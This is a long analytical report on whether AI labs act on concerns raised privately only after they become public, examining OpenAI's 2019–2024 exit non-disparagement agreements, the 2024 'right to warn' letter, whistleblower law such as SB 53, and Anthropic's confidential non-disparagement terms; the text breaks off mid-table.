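# Cases where concerns raised privately with AI labs changed nothing until made public

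## The claim and how each case is examined

AI labs are the companies that develop leading AI models, or the parts of larger companies that develop or sell them. They receive a good deal of criticism privately. A private concern is an objection, warning or request that someone brings to a lab through a channel the public cannot see, as when a researcher tells a manager that a team skipped a safety test, or an outside group emails a list of requests. People who have raised private concerns often say that doing so changed nothing until the concerns became public. A concern becomes public when a disclosure, such as a press report, forum post, open letter or unsealed court filing, lets people beyond the lab and the complainant know of it.

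This report examines that complaint through nine episodes between 2023 and 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They concern exit contracts, late safety documents, chatbots that talk to children, military customers and a decision not to call the police. How the labs treat private concerns matters to people outside them because many of the risks are visible only to people with internal access. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, bases its argument on this point.

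### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that AI labs act on concerns only once they are made public. The weak form is that labs failed to act on some concerns raised privately, then acted on them after they were made public.

People tend to switch between the weak and strong forms of the claim. In November 2025 a critic of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, posted a long indictment of the company on a forum. On Anthropic's confidential non-disparagement agreements (contracts in which a person promises not to criticise a company), the critic wrote: "Only when their similar practice became publicly known did Anthropic correct course." This statement covers one episode, so even if it is right, it supports only the weak form. An automatically generated summary under the post said instead that Anthropic "only backed off" after criticism of OpenAI's agreements, which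 changes the trigger from a disclosure about Anthropic to one about its competitor. The difference matters because the order of events is most of the evidence in cases like these, and a reader who took the summary for the critic's own words would get the order wrong.

One well-evidenced case is enough to establish the weak form of the claim. The strong form is false if any lab has changed something because someone asked privately. Such successes tend to leave no public trace, so the visible record leans towards failures. This selection bias affects everything that follows.

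Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* contains a candidate counterexample. In it, Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, welcomed Anthropic's plan to release its internal whistleblowing policy. He was pleased that Anthropic seemed to be choosing openness without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators. This counts only slightly against the strong form of the claim, because AIWI had been lobbying the labs publicly as well as privately.

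Many people probably believe a middle version of the claim, that labs usually need publicity before they act. This remains a guess, because checking it would require knowing how many private concerns a lab receives and how many it acts on. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) assesses what AIWI considers the fullest policy any leading lab has published. The reviewers found no performance indicators and no commitment to report regularly on how staff use the system for raising concerns.

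### Where a private concern can go

Most concerns are first raised in conversation. OpenAI (2026) tells staff in its Raising Concerns Policy that they can often best raise safety concerns during ordinary research, product development and launches, because judging these concerns requires a lot of context. In practice, that means talking to a manager, speaking up in a meeting or posting in the internal chat. When someone on a forum asked how Anthropic's anonymous reporting line worked, an employee replied that the realistic option would be to post in the relevant Slack channel.

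People can also raise concerns through formal routes, which treat different kinds of complaint differently. OpenAI's policy separates misconduct (fraud, harassment, breaking the law or company rules) from what it calls AI safety concerns, which are good-faith worries that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Someone who reports misconduct can go to a manager, human resources, the legal department or the Compliance team. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator if the allegation is credible, and normally gives an update within 30 days.

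For a safety concern, the Compliance team instead works with subject experts to determine whether the right decision makers had enough information. The team may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the proper people have already made. Or it may pass the concern up to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says that this is not a formal investigation, and that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction. An employee could therefore use the channel as OpenAI designed it, get a reply, and see the original decision stand. When an employee says they raised a concern internally and nothing happened, the process may have failed, or the company may have considered the concern and disagreed.

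Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous line for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety commitments. There is less detail about other companies. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, surveyed them for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to its published policy, Google pointed to its public code of conduct, and others said they had a policy but kept it private. In January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published a whistleblowing policy, so it apparently does not count a general code of conduct as one.

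The existence of a reporting channel is poor evidence that staff trust it. OpenAI introduced its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that by early June a group of insiders had published an open letter asking for better protection of AI whistleblowers, and that OpenAI replied by pointing to the hotline and its safety committee. One reason AIWI gives for avoiding such lines is that a company's lawyers must act for the company, whatever they owe the person complaining. OpenAI's 2026 policy gives the Compliance team a more central role, which AIWI counts as progress, but the policy has no appeal process for someone who disagrees with the outcome.

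AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if nearly everybody reports internally first, nearly all retaliation cases will involve people who did. Firmer support comes from a US Supreme Court ruling that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, do not protect someone who reports internally but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator.

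California has tried to strengthen internal reporting by law. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer of frontier models must let certain employees report dangers anonymously, update the reporter every month on its investigation, and share reports and responses at least every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports about breaches of the act's transparency rules or dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identifies OpenAI as the only publicly known developer large enough to have the duty as of late January 2026. Most of the concerns in the nine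 cases would have fallen outside the act anyway, because they were about contracts, customers, late documents or harms to one person at a time.

Staff can also circulate an internal petition, which shows management how many people agree but is hard to keep private because any signatory could talk to a reporter. Outsiders can write to a company or ask for a meeting, but no rule obliges the company to answer. Anthropic has an email address for users who find safety problems. Otherwise, an outsider mostly depends on knowing somebody at the company. The list of requests in *Asks for Anthropic*, for example, went privately to one employee two weeks before it went online.

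OpenAI staff may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress without telling the company, but OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. The policy's appendix explains that EU law may protect someone who goes public if they first reported the concern and nobody took appropriate action in time. A careful employee therefore has reason to complain privately first, whatever they expect to come of it, and most seem to do so. According to *Call on AI Companies*, three-quarters of the people who have received whistleblower awards from the SEC had first tried to deal with the matter inside their organisation. A private complaint behind a public scandal is therefore unsurprising, even at a company that handles complaints well, so each case should be judged on how the company dealt with the complaint.

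### Five questions for every case

1. What did someone raise, with whom and when?
2. How did the company answer before publicity?
3. What became public, and how?
4. What changed, and how soon?
5. What else could explain the change?

A case can fail at the first question. In June 2026 Anthropic reversed course after criticism that it had been quietly downgrading certain requests to its most capable model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the reversal came two days after the release. The company appears to have yielded to publicity, but the case is evidence that private criticism fails only if somebody had objected privately before the release, without result.

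The second question distinguishes silence, a promise and a reasoned refusal, because complainants often describe all three as being ignored. An Anthropic employee who replied to *Asks for Anthropic* wrote that many of the requests were impossible to carry out, and that the company had generally considered the others and preferred its current balance. This is a reasoned refusal, even if the reasons are poor. If publicity later reverses such a decision, it has changed the company's priorities rather than given it new information.

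For the third question, how a concern became public matters as well as what was published. A forum post can appear within days of the private complaint, while internal papers may take years to come out through a lawsuit, by which time the company may have changed the practice for other reasons. The public complaint can also differ from the private one. For example, an employee may ask for a safety test, a newspaper may report a cover-up, and the company may then respond to the newspaper's story. In that case, the fourth question has to be about what the employee asked for. The "how soon" part of that question is also hard to interpret, because a fix within hours of a news story suggests a link but may also mean that the fix was nearly ready.

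OpenAI's whistleblowing policy shows how many answers the fifth question can have. AIWI and a group of outside experts reviewed the October 2024 version and sent their findings privately to OpenAI's leadership. The new version of January 2026 wholly or partly met eight of their thirteen recommendations. The private findings may have prompted these changes, but OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before they arrived. AIWI was also running a public campaign, with more than 35 signatories, for labs to publish such policies. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, mentions two further influences, which are laws that require protection for whistleblowers, such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and similar steps that Anthropic had already taken. Any combination of these five possible causes could have shaped the policy. To tell which ones did, one would need to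 know what OpenAI would have done without each of them, and nobody can observe that.

### Grading outcomes and evidence

Each case gets a grade for its outcome and a grade for its evidence. In an invented example, an engineer asks a lab to test its chatbot's medical advice before release and gets no answer. The story then reaches a newspaper.

| Grade | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
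| Outcome: remedy | The company does what the complainant asked | The lab runs the whole test and holds the release until it has the results |
| Outcome: partial remedy | The company does some of it, or something weaker | The lab tests advice on heart disease only, a month after release |
| Outcome: words only | The company issues a statement or apology and does nothing else | The chief executive writes that the lab cares deeply about patients; nobody runs the test |
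| Outcome: no change | The company does nothing | The lab releases the chatbot and does not comment |
| Evidence: documented | Internal papers or the company's own account show it | The engineer's email comes out in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents |
| Evidence: attested | A named witness describes it | The engineer tells the newspaper about the email and lets it print her name |
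| Evidence: reported | Anonymous sources describe it | The newspaper cites two employees without naming them |
| Evidence: not shown | Nobody has produced evidence for it | A columnist writes that staff "must have" warned the lab |

The outcome grade compares what the company did with what the complainant wanted, which was not always wise. A case can therefore be graded "remedy" because the complainant asked for little, or "no change" even though the company took an ambitious request seriously.

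The public and private halves of a case often have different evidence grades. The public half is usually documented, because companies announce their reversals. The private half may rest on one person's memory or on sources whom only the reporter has met, and the claim about private concerns depends on that half. "Documented" is a grade for where the information comes from, so a company's account can be both documented and self-serving. OpenAI's statement that its revision was already under way may well be true, but a company in that position would also want people to believe it. An admission that embarrasses the company deserves more weight.

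"No change" is the hardest grade to give, because most complainants can establish only that nobody outside the lab saw a change, not that nothing changed. A lab can add a test, rewrite an internal rule or drop a plan without telling anyone. Even SB 53 gives the public little information. Its monthly updates go to the person who made the report, employees' reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, and the state attorney general's anonymised, aggregated yearly summaries begin only in 2027.

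Labs sometimes respond to criticism by appealing to work that outsiders can't see. A commenter under *Asks for Anthropic* complained of having criticised the company many times, only to hear that "this wouldn't seem so bad if you knew what was happening behind the scenes." The commenter conceded that this might be true, but neither they nor anyone else outside the company could check, so such an assurance can't count as a remedy. Still, the possibility of unseen work makes an outsider's report of inaction weaker than it sounds, and a change that a lab had half finished in private would look from outside like a quick concession to the press. Establishing that nothing changed before publicity therefore requires internal papers, the company's own account or a witness in a position to know. Without one of those, the finding is only that nobody outside saw a change.

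## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2019 to 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice within a week of a news story about it. The case is unusually well documented because former employees gave a journalist hundreds of pages of OpenAI's exit paperwork, including its emails to departing staff who had hesitated to agree.

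### How the agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, as share-like units that vest, or become the employee's property, on a schedule set in the contract. People in the technology industry treat vested equity much like salary already paid, which an employer can't take back. But OpenAI was a private company, so staff could sell their units only at tender offers, occasional sales that the company organised. A sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), and one person's units could be worth millions.

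The agreements took hold in four steps.

1. On joining, employees accepted terms that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or lose their vested units. A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims against an employer, so few people had reason to worry about it.
2. On leaving, they received the release itself and found much more in it. Signers promised, for the rest of their lives, not to make disparaging statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. They also accepted liability for any damages if they broke the promise.
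3. Signers promised to keep the terms secret too. As Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it.
4. OpenAI could punish a refusal by cancelling the vested units. It could also shut the person out of tender offers, which would leave them holding units they couldn't sell.

OpenAI had used exit agreements since at least 2017, when it was still a nonprofit with no equity to give. It added the threat to departing employees' equity in 2019.

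A contract normally requires each side to give something. In an ordinary exit deal, the company gives the leaver severance or some other benefit they would not otherwise get, in return for the leaver's promises. OpenAI's standard agreement offered leavers only what they already owned. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, describes an offer closer to the ordinary kind. By his account, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), he could have had nearly a million dollars of unvested equity if he had signed the exit papers, but he refused.

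It is unclear whether a court would have enforced such a contract, or how broadly it would have read it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a forum post that tried to list everyone who might have signed, read a clause against "interfering" with OpenAI's business relationships as forbidding almost anything that could hurt the company financially. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, thought this reading was much too broad. Beth Barnes, another signer, who went on to lead research at the AI evaluator METR, commented on the post that lawyers had since told her the agreement was probably unenforceable. She said she had always assumed it allowed reasonable, factual criticism, and could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions.

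Others took the threat more seriously. Hilton wrote in a post on 24 May 2024, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity." Departing employees had to decide quickly, with a lot of money at stake, and what they believed OpenAI might do influenced them more than the wording of the agreement.

The secrecy clause also kept people who signed from warning colleagues who left after them, so each departing employee faced the terms for the first time alone. Most current staff apparently didn't know about the terms. Outsiders could easily take a former employee's silence as a sign that the person had no criticisms.

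### What leavers raised privately

On 22 May 2024 the news site Vox published a selection of the leaked papers. In two cases Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign the exit documents, although the company's founding papers for the equity allowed 60. One employee asked that spring for another week to review the documents, and an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. A second asked for two more weeks. The representative warned that not signing could affect the employee's equity and added, "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book." Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer consulted by Vox, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual."

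Most people gave in at this point, according to Vox. One former employee declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents and, instead of warning that it could cancel his units, told him that he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. This approach let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, while leaving that equity close to worthless to the person who held it.

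These exchanges are good evidence that people objected and that OpenAI did not give in, but weaker evidence that its leaders heard a complaint about the policy as a whole. Two of the departing employees had asked for more time, a much smaller request than scrapping the clause, and the representative who refused them may have told nobody. The exchange with the lawyer is harder to explain that way, because somebody had to draft or approve the new wording. At least one person with some control over the exit papers therefore knew that a departing employee had challenged them, and responded by changing the threat. It is not clear who authorised the change.

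Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI generally smarter than humans. In a statement that June, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he said he had told OpenAI that he could not sign the exit agreement because he thought the policy was unethical. The company accepted his decision.

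Kokotajlo expected to lose his equity because of this. simeon_c, a user of the forum LessWrong, wondered publicly whether donors might compensate him, and Kokotajlo replied that the units were hard to value but had probably been "about 85% of my family's net worth at least." TIME later put the sum at about $2 million. Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say.

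His account of the private conversation rests on his word alone, though nobody at OpenAI appears to have disputed it. He left without signing, which was what he most wanted, but as far as anyone outside the company could see, the policy did not change before it became news.

### Six days in May

Piper's first story appeared on 17 May 2024, days after the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on long-term AI safety, resigned. It reported a lifelong ban on criticism, a ban on mentioning that ban, and a threat to vested equity. After publication, OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI's spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

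On the Saturday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further and acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised, saying that it should never have been there and that he had not known about it. He wrote that any former employee who had signed and was worried could contact him, and "we'll fix that too."

The leaked documents, published on Wednesday 22 May, cast doubt on whether OpenAI's leaders had known so little about the exit terms. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed a letter that plainly told departing employees they must sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that held the equity. These documents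 gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel units or exclude people from tender offers. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge.

Altman may have signed without reading, as executives often do. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Futurism adds that shortly before the documents came out, Altman denied at an all-staff meeting that he knew of the clause. Markov is a named witness to what Altman told staff, but his view of what Altman actually knew seems to rest on the same signatures that everyone else can see. He had also moved to Anthropic, a competitor, by the time he wrote the declaration. Kwon is harder to excuse because the main purpose of the letter he signed was to make the threat.

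Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that Wednesday. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual." On Thursday 23 May, six days after the first story, the company sent the messages to former staff.

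### Who got a release

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees from the clauses. In messages to them, OpenAI said that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Kokotajlo therefore kept the equity he had expected to lose.

OpenAI did not release former employees from non-disparagement clauses that were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Senior employees were the most likely to have negotiated such terms. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that the exception included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's departing chief scientist, and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic. Hilton guessed something similar. If they were right, the release left out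 some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI's leadership worked.

It was difficult to check how many of the others OpenAI had actually released. The forum post identified over 500 people who might have signed, only five of whom had publicly reported being released when it was written. It suggested that OpenAI had not emailed everyone. It also argued that former employees who kept quiet might still be bound, because the agreement barred them from disclosing that it existed. The post invited anyone who was free to say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest stronger evidence that they were still bound.

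Piper thought their suspicion was mistaken. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the release later told her that OpenAI had freed them, and many others had since told her the same. Except for people with mutual clauses, she knew of no one who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get one, but OpenAI freed them if they wrote to human resources. She also said that OpenAI would gain little by secretly keeping people bound after announcing their release, and that this would be hard to hide.

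Hilton, whom OpenAI had also told of his release, gave several reasons for the low public count, including that most people would rather not attach their names to a controversy. Another former employee commented under the post that he had felt unable to announce his release, because the email had freed him from the promise not to criticise OpenAI but apparently not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. He wrote back to ask for permission and got it.

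The emails also differed in legal strength. In some, OpenAI said it was "releasing" the recipient from the clauses. In others, it said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which leaves it free to change its mind. Barnes noted that her original agreement required any amendment to be in writing and signed by both parties, so the status of an email from OpenAI alone was uncertain. Suing a former employee after all this would be very awkward for OpenAI, and in practice that probably protects former staff better than the wording does.

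OpenAI was slower to give up its control over tender offers. On 22 May it told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. It did not promise that people could sell regardless of what they had signed or said. In late June, after more press coverage, OpenAI changed its rules so that current and former staff could take part in tender offers on equal terms.

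### Had the change already begun?

OpenAI's leaders claimed that the company had begun fixing its exit agreements before the story broke. In his apology, reproduced in Zee News' *OpenAI Never Clawed Back Any Employee's Vested Equity*, Altman said the team had been fixing the standard exit paperwork "over the past month or so." Kwon told staff, in a message leaked to Vox, that the provision had been in place since 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the long delay was his fault. His message deserves some weight because he was writing to colleagues and admitting a failure. But he wrote it after the story had broken, when it would have suited the company to say it was already fixing the problem. OpenAI has also given a somewhat different chronology, in which it noticed the language in February and began to update it in April.

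If the revision began in April, the timing fits well with Kokotajlo's departure. His refusal that month would have brought the clause, and a moral objection to it, to the attention of whoever handled his papers. The departing employee who hired a lawyer might have had the same effect. But no published document links either of them to the revision, and if OpenAI noticed the problem in February, it did so before Kokotajlo resigned. Private objections may well have started the change, but this has not been shown.

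There is also reason to doubt that OpenAI treated the revision as urgent. One set of exit papers with the old terms, signed by Lightcap, is dated 29 April 2024, and the emails in which OpenAI refused people more time are from the same spring. OpenAI could have stopped telling people that their equity was at risk without waiting for a new form, though a company can reasonably keep using an old form while its lawyers draft a new one.

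Even if the revision was real and nearly finished, it would have protected only people who left OpenAI from that summer onwards. Altman spoke of fixing the standard paperwork, but nobody at OpenAI has produced evidence of a plan, before 17 May, to free the hundreds of people who had already signed. On 18 May he invited worried former employees to contact him individually, which suggests that no message to all of them was about to go out. The general release came only after the leaked documents and the staff meeting. Publicity probably brought the new paperwork forward by weeks or months, and it very likely accounts for most of the release of former staff, which was the larger change.

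Much of the pressure seems to have come from inside OpenAI. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" within the company after the first story, and Bloomberg reported that employees, whose own equity was at stake, had been raising concerns ever since. Before the story ran on 17 May, the secrecy clause had limited objections to a handful of departing employees, each writing separately to human resources. Afterwards, hundreds of current employees could raise the same complaint at the same time, with the chief executive in the room. The publicity may have worked more by letting staff complain together than by shaming OpenAI.

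In June, Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had "only course-corrected under public pressure." This is probably right about the release of past leavers. It goes further than the evidence about the new paperwork, because he had already left and could not see what the legal team was drafting. The remedy covered most leavers but excluded those with mutual clauses. Internal papers document what happened before the concerns became public, which is rare. The case is a very good example of the weak form of the claim, that a lab sometimes acts on a private concern only after it becomes public. It doesn't support the strong form, since by OpenAI's own account the company had begun to change its papers before anyone outside was asking.

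### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the "right to warn" open letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks from AI do not yet involve breaking any law.

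They asked AI companies for four commitments, which Mowshowitz reprints in full:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bans criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other benefits
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
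- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed, stressed that he had no particular warning to give about his current or former employers and did not want to single out OpenAI. The first commitment would have mattered at other labs too, since Anthropic had its own confidential non-disparagement terms.

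The fourth drew the most criticism. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought some kind of whistleblower protection was sensible but called this version "obviously crazy", because it would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement. Lab leaders had long tolerated, and even supported, staff who talked publicly about the dangers of AI, on the understanding that they kept confidential material to themselves. He feared that this tolerance might not last if safety researchers came to be seen as potential leakers.

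Achiam's objection is strongest when applied to the labs' situation at the time, when they lacked a proper anonymous process. The signatories accepted that people should use such a process first once it existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public, which would have left each employee to decide what was worth disclosing. A lab that disliked this could have narrowed that freedom considerably by building the process.

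Two accounts from former OpenAI staff help explain why the signatories had so little faith in internal channels. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman seemed to agree but nothing much changed. Aschenbrenner said that he wrote a memo about weak protection against espionage, shared it with the board after a serious security incident, and received a warning from human resources for doing so. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned again. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure. Both accounts rest only on the men's own testimony, and both men left on bad terms.

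OpenAI responded to the letter in general terms, with a spokeswoman saying the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. By then it had largely met the first request, with the release of 23 May. It has moved some way towards the second through its anonymous reporting line and the whistleblowing policy it has since published. It has not accepted the fourth, because its policy still classes leaks to the media as misconduct.

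### Regulators and the law

Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) cited both the clauses in the agreements and the open letter when they wrote to Altman that summer. They attributed to the letter a statement that its signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". That statement does not appear in the letter, in which the signatories called for better procedures, but it is close to what Kokotajlo said about his own resignation.

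In July 2024 it became public that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements. Their complaint was narrower than the public argument about criticism and rested on a specific commission rule. The rule forbids companies to obstruct anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements contained no exemption for such reports, required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up the rewards that US law offers to successful whistleblowers. They asked the commission to investigate and to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

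OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Removing those terms did not fully address the complaint, because a company can let people criticise it in public and still restrict what they tell a regulator. OpenAI's current policy lets staff approach regulators. The complaint may have contributed to this, but its influence is hard to trace because the commission does not usually disclose its investigations.

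California has since made some of these restrictions unlawful. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer of frontier models may not adopt or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with it. The developer also may not retaliate against the employee for reporting. The idea of such protections was already in circulation before the OpenAI affair became public. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, had contained whistleblower protections since its introduction that February, three months before Piper's first story.

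SB 53 would also have done little for most of the people in that story, even those whose jobs it covers, because it gives no one a right to speak to the press or post on a forum. A lab could still ask a departing engineer to promise never to criticise it in public, as long as the promise allowed the reports that the act protects.

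## Anthropic's confidential non-disparagement terms and a list of requests sent to it privately

Anthropic had also asked some of its staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. It acknowledged this in July 2024, days after a comment about it on the forum LessWrong, and then loosened the terms for people who had already signed. Nobody has shown that anyone complained to the company about the terms beforehand, so the episode is better evidence of what publicity can do than of how Anthropic handles private complaints. A researcher privately sent an Anthropic employee a list of requests that summer, but Anthropic met several of them for reasons that seem to have had little to do with the list.

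### The comment and the reply

At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the site that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about the company, and never to tell anyone about the promise. He said he was confident because of private information he couldn't share. He declined to say how often it had happened, or whether his source had broken a contract by telling him.

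Several people replied that they had signed no such terms. One had left Anthropic in June 2023, which showed that the company did not ask every departing employee to sign. The others still worked there, so their denials were weaker evidence. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's current staff would not have seen their exit papers either.

Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on LessWrong within days (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had later decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed was free to say so, he wrote, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted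 to raise safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention the terms. Because his LessWrong account was new and unverified, another cofounder, Jack Clark, confirmed on Twitter that this was the company's official position.

Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, disputed the word "unclear". His own agreement had said explicitly that he could not discuss its existence or its terms. When he signed the "right to warn" letter on 4 June, which asked AI companies to give up such agreements, he was bound by his own. He thought McCandlish might not have known about it.

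When Habryka pressed the point, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Habryka wanted a plainer admission, but McCandlish's statement and Nanda's testimony are together enough to establish that the practice existed. It is still unclear how many people signed.

### How the terms differed from OpenAI's

According to McCandlish, Anthropic never tied the non-disparagement promise to vested equity, and Habryka had said from the start that he knew of no such link. Someone who refused Anthropic's terms would have lost a severance payment, whereas at OpenAI they could have lost most of their family's wealth.

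One commenter, a startup founder, said he had received severance templates for his own company from a leading investor and a leading law firm, and both contained a non-disparagement clause and a confidentiality clause. He said companies mostly want the confidentiality clause so that other employees don't learn how much a leaver got and ask for the same. If Anthropic's lawyers used a template like these, the promise not to criticise may have become secret without anyone at the company choosing that. This is a believable account of how the terms got there, but a weaker defence of keeping them, because Anthropic presents itself as a company that its own employees can hold to account, and Habryka thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad as at OpenAI.

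Another commenter said his judgement would depend on whether Anthropic had ever insisted on the clause after a departing employee asked to remove it. Nobody has said publicly that this happened. Habryka's source told an outsider, which is different from complaining to the company. The private half of the case therefore gets the lowest evidence grade, "not shown". The case can't support the claim that Anthropic ignored a private concern until it became public.

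### What moved Anthropic

Anthropic says it started revising its severance agreements on 1 June, about two weeks after the first story about OpenAI's agreements and about a month before Habryka's comment. If the date is right, the comment cannot have prompted the revision. The scandal at OpenAI probably did, since it is hard to think of another reason for Anthropic to review its agreements that week. Anthropic is the only source for the date, and gave it only after Habryka had exposed the practice. But many employees could have contradicted a false date, so it is probably true.

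Habryka's comment probably prompted Anthropic's disclosure and its concessions to people who had already signed. Anthropic had been revising its agreements for a month without telling the public, and one commenter complained that it should have spoken up when the OpenAI news broke. Removing a clause from a template helps only people who sign later versions. McCandlish announced every concession to past signers in his reply to Habryka, and nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic had planned them earlier.

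These concessions were limited. Nanda asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the agreements against criticism unrelated to safety. The company then released him from his whole agreement, but he noted that its position on other people remained unclear. McCandlish invited anyone else with concerns to email human resources, and said that Anthropic would keep honouring its obligations under mutual agreements.

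In 2025, a critic wrote that Anthropic changed course only when its own practice became known, while an automatic summary credited criticism of OpenAI. The critic was probably right about past signers, and the automatic summary was probably right about the templates.

### Nineteen requests

McCandlish had ended his reply by asking readers to keep up the pressure on Anthropic and other developers. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked AI labs' safety practices, answered "OK" and asked Anthropic to publish the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. He also reminded Anthropic that a year earlier it had promised a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

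Later that summer he wrote a list of nineteen requests, including both of these. He sent all but two to Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, and posted the full list two weeks later. He had picked Anthropic because he thought it was the best of the leading labs on safety and the most likely to listen.

The list is a poor test of private criticism because some of the requests were already public when he sent them privately, and two weeks is too short for a company to arrange outside audits or rewrite its security policy. The private route partly worked, since Hatfield-Dodds had passed the list to some colleagues. The table shows what happened to four of the requests.

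| Request | Later outcome | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a bug bounty for flaws in models | Remedy, August 2024 | Anthropic had promised one in 2023; no link to the list shown |
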